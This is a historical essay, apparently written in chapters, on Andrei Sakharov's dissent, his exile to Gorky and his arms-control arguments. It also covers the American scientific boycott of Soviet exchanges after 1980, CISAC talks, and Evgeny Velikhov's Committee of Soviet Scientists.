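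By 1967 Sakharov was also signing protests on behalf of people the state had arrested for their writings. Slavsky told a gathering of physicists that Sakharov was muddleheaded as a politician. The authorities removed Sakharov from one of his posts and halved his salary, according to *Chapter 4. The Turning Point* on the biographical site sakharov.space. He nevertheless remained a deputy scientific director at the Installation, a secret weapons centre, and could still telephone Leonid Brezhnev.

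That year he sent the leadership the secret memorandum on missile defence. Sakharov argued that a moratorium proposed by the United States would benefit both countries. American scientists made much the same argument at Pugwash. His widow, Elena Bonner, added in a letter to a newspaper that he would have allowed a small defence against one or a few missiles from an outlaw regime (Bonner 1999, *Sakharov's Advice on ABM Defense*). The 1972 treaty also permitted limited defences, although there is no record that his memorandum influenced it.

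Sakharov also wanted to discuss missile defence in public. He believed Western scientists had helped to restrain their own hawks before the 1963 treaty and could do so again if they saw a Soviet colleague argue for restraint. He wrote an article for the open press, but the leadership told him it was "unsuitable for publication", according to AIP's *Quantum Cosmology and Personal Responsibility*. The leadership would accept a private memorandum, but he now thought private advice was not enough.

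### The essay of 1968

Early in 1968 Sakharov began a long essay, *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom*. He started with the danger of nuclear war and again called for a moratorium on missile defence, then went on to famine, pollution and Stalin's crimes. His main proposal was convergence, in which the capitalist and socialist systems would gradually adopt each other's best features. He thought the only alternative was the ruin of mankind. Convergence required freedom to obtain information and to debate without fear, because otherwise demagogues could feed people myths and turn a country into a dictatorship.

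Sakharov made little effort to hide the essay. His secretary at the Installation typed it, and he read parts to Yuli Khariton, the Installation's scientific director, who was horrified. Copies began to circulate through samizdat, the practice of retyping unapproved texts and passing them on by hand. By the end of May the KGB had a copy, and its chairman, Yuri Andropov, sent the essay to the members of the Central Committee. At Andropov's request, Khariton urged Sakharov to withdraw it. Sakharov refused and sent a copy to Brezhnev.

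Accounts differ on how far Sakharov intended the essay to be published abroad. The Andrei Sakharov Foundation (2025) says in an anniversary article that he approached the leadership first and allowed the leak only after receiving no reply. According to sakharov.space, the dissident Andrei Amalrik had already given the text to foreign journalists without Sakharov's knowledge when Sakharov wrote to Brezhnev. The Amsterdam newspaper *Het Parool* printed a shortened version in July, and the *New York Times* followed with the full text on 22 July. Publishers abroad printed 18 million copies in 1968 and 1969.

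Slavsky offered Sakharov a way out if he would state that the foreign edition had appeared without his permission and did not reflect his views. Sakharov refused, and in August 1968 the authorities barred him from secret work. The next year he became a senior researcher at the academy's Physics Institute in Moscow, with less status and much lower pay.

Readers abroad paid attention partly because of who Sakharov was. Western liberals were delighted that someone inside the Soviet weapons programme shared their hopes, and conservatives liked his criticism of Soviet society. Bonner points out that Moscow had agreed in June 1968 to begin negotiations on missile defence, and that no evidence has appeared that the essay was instrumental in that decision. The foreign editions came out in July, so any influence on the decision would have had to come from the typescripts then circulating in Moscow.

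### Denunciation by fellow academicians

In mid-August 1973 a deputy procurator-general warned Sakharov that his meetings with foreigners could breach his duty to protect state secrets. Sakharov responded by inviting about 30 Western correspondents to his flat. He told them that he supported détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers, but that it would be dangerous if the West accepted it on Soviet terms without asking for Soviet society to open up. On 28 August newspapers began to carry a letter in which 40 members of the Academy of Sciences accused him of opposing détente and discrediting the honour of a Soviet scientist. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs, excerpted in *Time* magazine as *Sakharov*, that the press campaign that followed drew in writers, steelworkers and milkmaids.

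The signatories included at least one leading figure in Soviet Pugwash, the physicist Moisei Markov, who later chaired its committee. A Chronicle of Current Events, in *About Sakharov, Dec ’73* (2016), a translation from an underground human-rights journal, lists him among nine of the signatories. Khariton also signed, as did Semenov, who had praised the government's view of nuclear weapons at the mass gathering of Soviet scientists in September 1957. Their signatures are poor evidence of what they thought, because the KGB had initiated the campaign and they could have lost their positions by refusing. But political prisoners in the Perm camps wrote that the signatures made it easier for their jailers to torment them.

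Some prominent scientists did not join the denunciation of Sakharov. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa kept his distance from public affairs and showed the leadership respect, but refused every attempt to involve him in anything dubious. An account in Russian on the mathematics site mi-ras.ru adds that he could sometimes help people in trouble. Others later pretended to have behaved as he had, including one who claimed that he too had declined to sign against Sakharov in 1973. A scientist of Kapitsa's rank could evidently refuse to join a denunciation without becoming a dissident.

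Foreign scientists gave Sakharov some protection. In September 1973 the US National Academy of Sciences threatened to stop cooperating in scientific exchanges because of his treatment, as the Federation of American Scientists (1973) reported with surprise. He remained free for another six years, while courts sent less famous dissidents to prison camps. When he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, 72 full and corresponding members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences condemned the award. One corresponding member, Veniamin Levich, asked them in an open letter how they could sign something "so far removed from truth and justice" (A Chronicle of Current Events, *Sakharov's Friends & Foes, Dec '75*, 2016).

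### Exile in Gorky

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and Sakharov called for their withdrawal in interviews with Western media. On 22 January 1980 KGB officers stopped the car taking him to work. Officials stripped him of his awards and flew him without trial to Gorky, an industrial city closed to foreigners. He had to report to the police every ten days, and he could not leave the city, meet foreigners or correspond with anyone abroad, according to A Chronicle of Current Events' *Sakharov in exile, January-April 1980* (1980). A police guard turned away most visitors, and a jamming device blocked foreign radio in his flat. American scientists responded by boycotting exchanges with the Soviet academy.

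The Academy of Sciences condemned Sakharov but did not expel him. He kept his job at the Physics Institute, and over the next seven years its physicists visited him 23 times to discuss their work. When he asked to attend the academy's general meeting in March 1980, its leaders replied that they did not anticipate his participation. In his *Open Letter to the President of the Academy of Sciences* (1980), Sakharov asked whether they would defend him and other persecuted scientists. He wrote that scientists now bore such responsibility for the fate of the world that they had to be independent of the bureaucracy and especially of the secret police.

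Bonner became his link with the outside world. The authorities did not restrict her movements at first, and she made more than 100 trips to Moscow with his manuscripts, which she passed to foreign journalists. The manuscripts included his most detailed work on arms control, *The Danger of Thermonuclear War* (1983), an open letter to the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell.

Sakharov agreed with Drell that nuclear war would be collective suicide and that nuclear weapons made sense only to deter a nuclear attack. He concluded that the West should stop relying on them to deter a conventional invasion and pay for stronger conventional forces instead. The two men disagreed about how many nuclear weapons were enough. Drell thought the United States was safe as long as it could retaliate with devastating force. Sakharov objected that an aggressor might start a limited war and expect the victim to surrender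 rather than commit suicide by escalating. He thought that to prevent this, each side needed rough equality at every level at which the other might choose to fight. He accepted that this could mean another ten or fifteen years of the arms race.

Sakharov worried most about large missiles in fixed underground silos, which made up most of the Soviet force. Each could carry several warheads and destroy several enemy silos, but was itself easy to destroy. Using figures from the American press, he considered what would happen if the United States built 100 of its planned MX missiles, with ten warheads each, and aimed two warheads at each of 500 Soviet silos. If each warhead had a 60 per cent chance of destroying a silo, the chance that a silo survived both would be 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. Only 80 Soviet missiles would be left, so each American missile would have destroyed about four. In a crisis,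 a country that depends on such missiles has a strong reason to launch them before it loses them.

Sakharov therefore wanted negotiators to abolish silo missiles, but doubted that the Soviet Union would give up its lead in them for nothing. He thought the West should perhaps spend a few billion dollars on the MX if that was what it took to abolish them, although he would have preferred it to have the missile "only potentially". If the Soviet Union verifiably destroyed its silo missiles, he thought the West should scrap the MX and disarm further.

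The letter appeared in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 1983, and many Western peace campaigners disliked it. In July Soviet newspapers published an attack accusing Sakharov of proposing to use nuclear weapons to intimidate the Soviet people into surrender. Four academicians signed it but probably did not write it. Sakharov had actually argued for equality as a step towards complete nuclear disarmament, though his critics could point to his remarks on the MX. The post office normally held back his mail, but about 2,500 letters, many of them threatening, then reached his flat promptly, according to *Chapter 6. In Exile* on sakharov.space.

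In 1981 Sakharov and Bonner fasted for 17 days until the KGB let his stepson's fiancée emigrate. In May 1984 the authorities charged Bonner with slandering the Soviet system and stopped her from leaving Gorky, which cut his main route to the outside world. He began another fast to demand that she receive medical treatment abroad. Hospital staff force-fed him and choked him to make him open his mouth, and after more than three weeks he gave in. He resumed the strike in 1985. He recalled that by that August his weight had fallen from about 175 pounds to 138. The authorities finally let Bonner travel. In return, he signed a paper accepting that they could refuse to let him go abroad, according to letters smuggled to her relatives and reported in Papers Past's *Dissident ‘signed away his rights’*.

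Sakharov's fasts had won two people freedom of movement and badly damaged his health, but they had not brought him back to Moscow. In October 1986 he wrote to ask for an end to his isolation, and offered to make no more public statements except when he could not remain silent. In December Gorbachev telephoned to tell him that he could return. When reporters met his train, Sakharov credited the support of foreign scientists and statesmen, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Unrepentant Sakharov returns to Moscow*. Von Hippel, who organised a disarmament forum in Moscow that February with Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the academy, thinks the release may have been timed to keep Sakharov's exile from becoming an issue there. In *Sakharov and SDI*, a letter to a science newspaper, Lawrence Cranberg suggested that Sakharov's doubts about American missile defence may also have made him useful to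 Gorbachev.

### The Moscow forum of February 1987

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against Soviet missiles. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Gorbachev discussed cutting strategic weapons by half. The talks failed because Gorbachev tied every reduction to limits on SDI, and Reagan refused those limits. Diplomats called this linkage the "package".

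Three days before the forum, von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, president of the Federation of American Scientists, visited Sakharov's flat. Stone suggested that Sakharov urge Gorbachev to ignore SDI and accept the cuts. Sakharov said he had been thinking along the same lines. The KGB recorded the conversation and sent a partial transcript to Gorbachev. The transcript came to light in 1992 with several passages underlined. Von Hippel describes underlined passages about the power of Soviet warheads, the number of missiles in silos and Sakharov's chances of travelling abroad, but does not mention any underlining of the argument about SDI.

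Sakharov spoke three times at the forum. In *Of Arms and Reforms*, the text he gave to *Time*, he called SDI a "Maginot line in space", after the French fortifications that failed to stop the German army in 1940. He argued that the Soviet Union could destroy SDI's space stations with space mines and anti-satellite weapons, or overwhelm the system with decoys and extra warheads.

Defenders of the package reasonably objected that a defence that was hopeless against the existing Soviet force might work against a much smaller one, so disarming could leave the Soviet Union helpless. Sakharov replied that the United States was unlikely to deploy SDI once disarmament had begun, because the programme would lose its popularity and Congress would probably block it. If the United States did deploy it, the Soviet Union could halt its reductions, build mobile missiles that were harder to destroy, and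 develop weapons against the space stations. This would cost about as much as continuing the arms race under the package. Dropping the package would therefore leave the Soviet Union no weaker than keeping it, even if the United States deployed SDI, and could lead to deep cuts by both countries.

Part of his forecast soon came true. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, told Reagan that Congress would make deep cuts to SDI's funding if the administration reinterpreted the 1972 treaty to allow tests in space.

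*Pravda* reported Sakharov's criticism of SDI but left out his criticism of the package, so Soviet readers could not follow the argument. Some Soviet strategists at the forum attacked his proposal, and Velikhov and the foreign-policy specialist Andrei Kokoshin argued at length against some of his ideas. But von Hippel included the proposal when he summarised the forum's conclusions for Gorbachev at the Kremlin. On 26 February, ten days after the forum closed, the Politburo agreed to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately. The treaty that followed in December eliminated about 2,700 missiles.

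Gorbachev later wrote that he had discussed the forum with the Politburo before it decided to "untie the Reykjavik package". This is stronger evidence of scientists' influence than anything in the missile-defence case of the 1960s, where no leader is on record crediting them. But he wrote after the event, in a book that presented his policies to the public. In the passage that von Hippel quotes, he credits an "international intellectual elite" without naming Sakharov.

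Two other influences were at least as important. Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a memo on 25 February that argued passionately for dropping the linkage. It is the only known document of the three that both makes the case and reached Gorbachev just before the decision. Yakovlev relied mainly on public opinion in Europe and the United States, so he did not need Sakharov's technical argument. Velikhov's group had already used a technical argument of its own to convince Gorbachev that the Soviet Union could defeat SDI for a tenth of what the Americans spent, which gave him much less reason to fear cutting his missiles.

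The Politburo also did less than Sakharov had asked. He had wanted to separate the cuts in intercontinental missiles from SDI as well, and he was still calling for this afterwards in a text printed by The New York Review of Books. The decision on medium-range missiles was more cautious and fitted Yakovlev's concern with European opinion particularly well. By arguing that it was safe, Sakharov, one of the country's foremost weapons physicists, probably made the decision easier for Gorbachev, though Gorbachev might well have made it without him.

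### Access and independence

Sakharov lost his access to Soviet leaders because of his dissent. He last spoke to Brezhnev in 1967, about pollution in Lake Baikal, and to Andropov in August 1968, about demonstrators arrested on Red Square. In 1970 he and two colleagues wrote to the leadership that science and the economy could not advance without democracy. They received no answer, and the KGB put listening devices in his flat. He also lost access to information, and in 1987 he warned his audience that he was relying on published sources and might not know certain details. But his private advice had rarely changed a decision even when ministers took his calls, so he gave up less influence than his rank might suggest.

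In return he gained foreign listeners. His secret work had kept him away from Pugwash and the other meetings where Soviet and American scientists argued about missile defence. Once he was a dissident, visitors like Stone sought him out because he did not speak for the government, though this also meant he could not promise them anything on its behalf. Foreigners who admired his courage did not always accept his views on weapons, as the reaction to his letter to Drell showed.

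Sakharov thought that any discussion of arms should include how governments treat their critics. He told Drell that citizens who cannot criticise their leaders cannot restrain them, and that the Soviet public did not even know who had decided to invade Afghanistan. Such a state can also hide its actions from other countries, and in 1973 he warned that a disarmed world might face a powerful Soviet Union concealing everything behind a mask of peace. He therefore thought lasting disarmament required free speech, free movement and the release of political prisoners.

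One objection is that verification can take the place of trust. The two governments checked the 1972 agreements by satellite while the Soviet Union imprisoned its dissidents. Sakharov seems to have partly accepted this. He told Drell that negotiations should continue even when relations were bad, and in 1987 he wanted deep cuts at once, although many political prisoners were still in the camps. He argued that reform and disarmament would help each other, since an arms race would strengthen opponents of reform. His case is strongest for activities that satellites cannot detect, where outsiders may depend on someone inside the country being free to report a violation.

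Velikhov never broke with the state, and from 1985 he and his colleagues achieved more on arms control than Sakharov did. They advised Gorbachev, shaped his view of SDI and arranged for Americans to monitor a Soviet nuclear test site. But Gorbachev wanted to change course. Sakharov had also been a quiet adviser, under Khrushchev and Brezhnev, and had achieved little that way apart from a possible part in the 1963 treaty.

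Quiet advisers were also less able to raise the issue that mattered most to Sakharov, the release of political prisoners. When Gorbachev telephoned him in Gorky in December 1986, Sakharov said that freeing him alone was not enough. In January 1988 he met Gorbachev at the Kremlin through Velikhov's new international foundation, which had invited Sakharov onto its board, and handed over a list of political prisoners. Gorbachev told him that they could not go too quickly, but had an aide take the list. A year later Sakharov could say that most prisoners of conscience were free. He won a seat in the new Soviet parliament in 1989 and died that December, a few hours after arguing there for an end to the Communist Party's monopoly on power.

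## The academy exchanges and the American boycott of 1980

When the Soviet authorities exiled Andrei Sakharov to Gorky in January 1980, the US National Academy of Sciences had been exchanging visitors with the Soviet Academy of Sciences for 21 years. Many American scientists now wanted to stop the exchanges. Others thought a boycott would hurt Soviet scientists without influencing the Soviet government.

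The exchange grew out of an agreement on cultural contacts that the American and Soviet governments signed in January 1958. At the Soviets' request, the agreement provided for a programme between the two countries' academies, whose presidents signed the first memorandum in 1959. Until then, an American who wanted to consult a Soviet colleague often had to look for one in Soviet journals. The American's university, the State Department, the colleague's employer and the Soviet authorities all had to approve the meeting. In *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication*, the historian Anna Doel (2025) describes the academies' programme as the channel for most scientific contact in that period.

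### Who could travel and what they could study

Each academy normally nominated the scientists it sent. The host could name people it especially wanted, but the Soviet side almost never sent them, according to *Statement by Philip Handler* (1980), a speech the American academy's president gave at a conference in Madrid. Handler also complained that distinguished Soviet scientists often accepted invitations to speak abroad but then did not appear or were replaced by weaker substitutes.

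American visitors and hosts were volunteers. The Soviet Union let only officially approved scientists travel and ordered hosts to receive whomever the authorities chose, Handler told a congressional hearing recorded in *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (U.S. Congress, 1980). The American government also interfered, refusing some Soviet visitors visas and keeping others out of particular laboratories or restricting what Americans could discuss with them. The National Research Council recounts that some of the intended hosts protested, with little success, that the United States would gain from the visits because their own work was already in print while the Soviet research was largely unknown.

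The two sides also had to agree on topics. In 1959 the US Public Health Service approved research on cold climates, which would have given Americans access to polar regions near Soviet missile sites and radar stations. "The Soviets froze up like permafrost," the geologist Wallace Atwood wrote to the president of the American academy, and the subject stayed off the programme. In Madrid in 1980, Handler was still complaining that the Soviet Union closed the Arctic, the permafrost belt and the Kamchatka peninsula to foreign earth scientists and biologists.

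Doel says the programme grew from about 20 visits a year to hundreds. Handler gave a much lower figure in 1980 of about 30 people in each direction, who stayed for a combined 100 months. Doel may be counting workshops and other contacts as well as the individual visits that Handler described. Under a separate and larger government programme, which began during the détente of the early 1970s, some 1,500 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's laboratories in 1979.

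Most of the academies' visits concerned basic science, so they probably spread few ideas about dangerous technology, but they let scientists get to know each other. In 1977, after surveying more than 100 American participants, a panel of the American academy reported that Americans had probably taught more than they had learned. The panel still valued the exchange, partly because American scientists could use it to protest about human rights.

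### The campaign for Orlov and Shcharansky

In May 1976 Yuri Orlov, a physicist who worked on particle accelerators, founded the Moscow Helsinki Group. Its members publicised evidence that the Soviet government was breaking its human-rights promises in the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 agreement among 35 states. In January 1977 the Communist Party's Secretariat decided to stop Orlov's activities, and the KGB arrested him the next month, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2014). After a three-day trial in May 1978, a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five years of internal exile. Another member, the computer specialist Anatoly Shcharansky, went to prison for treason, espionage and anti-Soviet agitation.

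American scientists reacted to Orlov's sentence within days. The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists Cancel USSR Visits To Protest Trial of Dissident* reported that a delegation of 19 about to leave for a symposium in Moscow voted unanimously to stay home, and that the Harvard physicist Nicolaas Bloembergen cancelled a tour of more than three weeks. Another American explained his cancellation in a letter to a Soviet colleague, writing that he was no lawyer but that "a scientist knows when the answer comes out wrong". Physics Today printed the letter that September.

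At Berkeley, a group called Scientists for Orlov and Shcharansky (SOS) began organising a moratorium on scientific exchange. The idea was controversial because scientists traditionally saw themselves as members of one international community. About 500 Western scientists joined at first, rising to 2,400 after Shcharansky's trial, according to Berkeley Lab's *Morris (Moishe) Pripstein*, a profile of the main organiser. The signers included 13 Nobel laureates and 113 members of the National Academy of Sciences. Most promised to withhold all personal cooperation with the Soviet Union until both men were free, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported. Others were willing to stay in existing exchanges but not to attend conferences in the Soviet Union, and they would oppose any expansion of the programme.

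Within weeks Sakharov and the mathematician Naum Meiman smuggled out a letter, written on behalf of many dissidents, that praised the campaign, according to an organiser's account published by the American Physical Society. Moscow radio and *Pravda* denounced it. The letter is good evidence that dissidents wanted the boycott, but ordinary Soviet researchers, who would lose their foreign contacts, could not safely say what they thought.

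### The suspension of joint meetings

In February 1980 the council of the National Academy of Sciences voted 10 to 3 to suspend all joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new projects with the Soviet academy for six months, in protest at Sakharov's exile. Some who voted against the suspension may have wanted stronger measures, according to Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980). The first event affected was a conference on lasers at the University of Arizona, which 20 Americans and 15 Soviet scientists had been due to attend.

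The council left individual visits alone because it thought each American scientist should decide whether to go. When one asked Handler what he would do, he said he would not go. The council did give up the joint meetings, which were the academy's own responsibility because it helped choose the topic, place and participants. The academy valued these meetings most because the organisers picked fields in which the two countries were about equally strong, whereas individual visits had always included some of what Handler called "scientific tourism". Visitors in both directions filled that year's quota of individual places, although American hosts became harder to find.

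The Federation of American Scientists wanted individuals to go further. Its pledge committed signers to stay out of official exchanges with the Soviet government, in either country, until Sakharov was free. The federation argued that the Soviet authorities could not easily dismiss many separate decisions as a hostile political campaign. The pledge would also end on his release, so it would put pressure on the authorities without punishing them.

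To test support, six prominent scientists sent a questionnaire to 1,280 members of the National Academy of Sciences. They had 260 replies after about eight days of post. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Adopts Sakharov* (1980) reports that three-quarters of those who answered chose the pledge, and half were ready to end all federally funded exchange until Sakharov's release. The federation called the results striking. But four-fifths of the members had not answered, so the roughly 195 who chose the pledge were 15 per cent of those asked, and people with strong feelings were probably quicker to reply.

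SOS added Sakharov's name to its campaign. In an appeal printed among *Letters to the Editor*, it called for a worldwide moratorium from 12 May 1980, the fourth anniversary of the Moscow Helsinki Group. About 7,900 scientists in 44 countries eventually joined. When the academy's six-month suspension ended, the prisoners were no better off, and American mathematicians were angry at new evidence that Soviet institutions were keeping young Jews out of mathematics. The council extended the suspension indefinitely.

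### Arguments for and against a boycott

David Apirion, a microbiologist from St Louis, made a month-long visit under the exchange in 1980. He openly visited people the state had refused permission to emigrate, and spoke about their situation at the start of a lecture in Kyiv. The authorities jailed him for a night. Apirion concluded that Soviet science existed to maintain secrecy and control, that commissars rather than scientists were in charge, and that foreigners could therefore learn little of value from it. "Should we sacrifice our principles and dignity to the Moloch of scientific progress?" he asked. He never took part in the exchange again.

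Valentin Turchin, an émigré who had led Amnesty International's Moscow group, argued to Congress that friendly gestures weakened the Kremlin moderates whom many in the West hoped to strengthen. In his view, the moderates disliked democracy as much as the hard-liners did but were more cautious because they expected the West to hit back, so when it did not, the hard-liners looked right. He proposed suspending all contacts for a year and then deciding what to do based on Soviet behaviour.

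Herman Feshbach, the president of the American Physical Society, doubted that scientists had much influence. In *Let's not boycott Soviet physicists*, published in Physics Today, he argued that a scientific boycott would add little to the American grain embargo and the withdrawal from the Moscow Olympics. Hard-liners seemed to be gaining power in Moscow, and they cared less about scientific collaboration. He wanted to keep the bilateral meetings as long as they were scientifically worthwhile and Americans used each one to object to the treatment of Sakharov and other scientists.

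A group of American climate scientists had already accepted an invitation to a joint symposium in Siberia that summer. Their leader, John Imbrie of Brown University, asked each of them whether to go. One called refusing "basically a matter of principles" but also saw some physical risk in going. Another wanted to make "a small personal protest". A colleague who favoured going was more frightened by anti-Soviet propaganda in the United States, and another wrote, "We should keep the personal contacts alive." Doel recounts that the State Department unofficially offered them a way out, but four attended.

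Some scientists tried to keep contact while avoiding official hosts. According to Physics Today's *Sakharov exile triggers reaction in US physics community*, the Committee of Concerned Scientists helped sponsor a physics conference in April 1980 at the Moscow home of Viktor Brailovsky, who had been unable to get permission to emigrate. The conference supported people whom the official exchange left out, though they took most of the risk. The authorities jailed Brailovsky later that year.

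Some émigrés saw an advantage in the official visitors. In a letter that Physics Today described in 1979, the physicist Edward Lozansky wrote that these visitors carried more weight at home because the Soviet government had hand-picked them. Victor Weisskopf had valued the Soviet delegates to Pugwash for much the same reason.

### The prisoners' release and the cost to science

By November 1980 William Carey, executive officer of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, thought the boycott was "availing next to nothing", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The folly of boycotting USSR science*. The three best-known prisoners were not freed until 1986. Shcharansky left that February in an East-West prisoner swap, Orlov went to the United States in October, and Sakharov returned to Moscow in December. The Online Archive of California's guide to the campaign's papers,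 *Scientists For Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky records, 1975-2010*, credits both the American government and SOS for the releases.

The American government seems to have been mainly responsible for Orlov's release. According to Human Rights Watch's *Remembering Yuri Orlov* (2020), the American diplomat Rozanne Ridgway asked a human-rights campaigner to suggest a prisoner while she was preparing for the Reykjavik summit, and wrote down Orlov's name. Notes of a Politburo meeting on 22 September 1986 show Gorbachev agreeing to free only Orlov from an American list of 25 people. As part of the deal, the two governments also exchanged an American journalist for a Soviet spy.

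The scientists' campaign may have helped make Orlov well known enough to be chosen for release. In the Los Angeles Times article *Freed Soviets Decry Kremlin Emigration Policy*, he said that Moscow had mainly freed people whose cases affected the country's image, including him. His explanation supports the view that publicity helped, but it does not show that losing scientific exchanges influenced the Soviet leaders.

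The threat of a boycott may have done more to protect Sakharov's membership of the Soviet academy than to win anyone's release. According to the Federation of American Scientists, which was campaigning on his behalf, some senior Soviet scientists were evidently planning to stay away from the academy's general meeting in March 1980 because they feared that Western colleagues would ostracise them if the academy expelled him. Still, a threat would plausibly work better here, because Soviet academicians had no power to free anyone but could prevent an expulsion, which needed a two-thirds majority, by not voting for it.

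By March 1984 communication between American and Soviet physicists had fallen to a historic low, and the last joint high-energy physics programme at a Soviet accelerator had ended, according to Physics Today's *Restoring US-Soviet communications in science*. The boycott was only one cause. In 1982 Washington let a general agreement on scientific cooperation lapse in protest at events in Poland. Budget cuts at the National Science Foundation helped reduce the academies' exchange from 167 person-months each way in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s. Contact held up better in other fields. Work under a 1972 environmental agreement continued, and Doel found that many American participants remember the 1980s as a golden age.

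Robert Marshak, who had invited the first Soviet physicists to visit the United States after the war, believed boycotts had sometimes worked in the 1970s. But by 1984 he thought they would only deepen suspicion, and that Americans could do more for human rights by talking to Soviet colleagues.

The National Academy of Sciences reached a similar conclusion in 1985 and restored the full programme while Sakharov was still in Gorky. Its council had realised that its links with the Soviet academy were now too weak to offer any realistic hope of help with human-rights cases. The Soviet academy gradually began to answer questions about individual scientists, but would intervene only for its own former employees, who made up less than a tenth of the names on American lists. In 1988 its president admitted at a Moscow press conference that many scientists had been treated improperly. The National Research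 Council calls this admission probably the most significant direct effect of the American academy's stand on human rights. By then the suspension had been over for three years, and Gorbachev's reforms had made such an admission much safer.

Orlov still thought that scientists should sometimes refuse to cooperate. Interviewed in January 1987 for Physics Today's *Orlov provides perspectives on Gorbachev's reforms*, he said that a boycott was justified when the Soviet authorities regularly kept invited scientists at home and tried to send others in their place. He also suggested milder steps, such as turning away the substitutes or staying away from a Soviet conference that excluded dissidents. In a speech to the American academy, printed as Orlov (1988) in *Science and Human Rights*, he argued that Moscow was now extremely interested in scientific contact and had more to gain from it than the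 Americans did, so if it threatened to walk away, it would be bluffing.

Orlov's advice differs from Feshbach's partly because the Soviet government had changed. A boycott can put pressure on a government only if it wants the contact, and Gorbachev wanted it much more than Soviet leaders had in 1980. Orlov's conditions were also much easier to meet than a demand to release a famous prisoner, and they concerned the exchange itself.

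### Arms-control talks during the suspension

In September 1979 Handler and the president of the Soviet academy, Anatoly Aleksandrov, tentatively agreed to set up a joint working group on arms control. The American academy went ahead after Sakharov's exile, and in May 1980 it created the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), with 16 members under Marvin Goldberger, president of the California Institute of Technology. It proposed talks to the Soviet academy in Moscow in June and again in the United States in August. According to a Soviet party document of December 1980 in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016), an American academy official thought such talks could be one way to restore the meetings his side had broken off.

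The council considered arms control so important that it exempted the subject from its suspension. The two academies' groups held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and began regular closed meetings in January 1982, three years before the wider programme resumed. The Federation of American Scientists had also exempted diplomatic contacts about war and peace from its pledge. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, could therefore sign the pledge and still discuss a ban on anti-satellite weapons with Evgeny Velikhov at a CISAC meeting.

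According to Physics Today, these discussions helped persuade the Soviet government to announce a unilateral halt to anti-satellite tests in August 1983. Some influence is plausible, because the halt was a specific policy on a subject the scientists had discussed. But Reagan had announced his missile-defence programme that March, so Soviet leaders had their own reason to seek limits on weapons in space.

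CISAC gave specialists a regular place to discuss nuclear weapons while their academies were holding no other joint meetings. The National Academies now say that it provided communication "when no other channel existed". This is an exaggeration, since individual visits continued throughout the suspension. CISAC began a similar dialogue with Chinese scientists in 1988.

Orlov was sceptical of Soviet scientists who joined peace organisations with official permission. He knew of no Soviet member of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War who had publicly criticised Soviet nuclear policy, and concluded that Soviet participation had improved only the government's image. But public criticism is a poor test of an approved intermediary such as Velikhov, who had to argue in private to keep his access.

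### The break with Russian science after 2022

American and Russian scientists kept working together after the Soviet Union collapsed. In the 1990s nuclear specialists from both countries developed new safeguards for the Russian arsenal, and American astronomers raised money for Russian colleagues. Relations worsened after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and deteriorated quickly after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

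The arguments that followed resembled those of 1980. Some American scientists wanted to isolate Russian researchers and direct resources to Ukraine, while others did not want to penalise the researchers for their government's actions. But Doel points out that this time the advocates of isolation have won. International forums have excluded Russian scientists, and some have had their names removed from articles they co-wrote. Few American scientists are now willing to start collaborating with Russians, who may risk treason charges at home if they take part.

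Doel suggests scientists now also have less reason to resist the break. During the Cold War, Americans needed Soviet colleagues to get data from a large part of the world, but global research networks now supply much of it. Scientists on both sides also saw the Cold War as a common threat to academic freedom, and that sense of a shared cause has faded.

The aims of the two boycotts differ too. Most of the Americans who signed in 1978 would resume cooperation when Orlov and Shcharansky were freed, and the Federation of American Scientists' pledge would end with Sakharov's release, so the Soviet government knew what it had to do to end them. SOS proposed its 1980 worldwide moratorium for a limited period and linked it to action on the Helsinki agreement. Those who favour isolating Russian scientists hope this will help push Russians to demand reform of their government, a goal that gives scientists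 no clear point at which to resume contact.

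## Soviet physicists and the joint monitoring of nuclear weapons, 1983–1989

Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who worked on nuclear fusion and high-powered lasers, was one of the Soviet participants in the CISAC talks. He had been a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences since 1978 and also advised the party's Central Committee on advanced weapons. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow* (1997), he said that all his experience with the United States began with CISAC. Between 1986 and 1989 he also brought American scientists, congressmen and reporters to the edge of a nuclear test site, to a disputed radar, to a laser laboratory and to a warship carrying a nuclear warhead. There they could measure or photograph things that the two governments had been arguing about for years.

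### The Committee of Soviet Scientists

Soviet physicists had argued about missile defence in space long before Reagan announced SDI in March 1983. In the late 1960s some of them proposed shooting down warheads with lasers or particle beams. Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet fusion programme, opposed the idea, and the government stopped the work around 1972. Around 1980 the rocket designer Vladimir Chelomey went directly to Brezhnev with a plan for interceptors in orbit, and a commission under a deputy defence minister rejected it. In *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*, Velikhov (1989) compared these disputes to vaccinations that prepared Soviet scientists for SDI.

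In the spring of 1983 Velikhov organised the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat, a group within the academy. His deputies were Andrei Kokoshin; Roald Sagdeev, a plasma physicist who directed the Space Research Institute; and Sergei Kapitsa, a physicist who presented a weekly television science programme. The committee wrote an open letter asking American scientists whether they still opposed missile defence. Only the Federation of American Scientists answered directly. Its leaders went to Moscow that November, although the federation had joined the partial boycott over Sakharov. According to *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989), Velikhov wanted to reverse the roles of the 1960s by having Soviet scientists try to convince the American government, through American scientists, that missile defence was a mistake.

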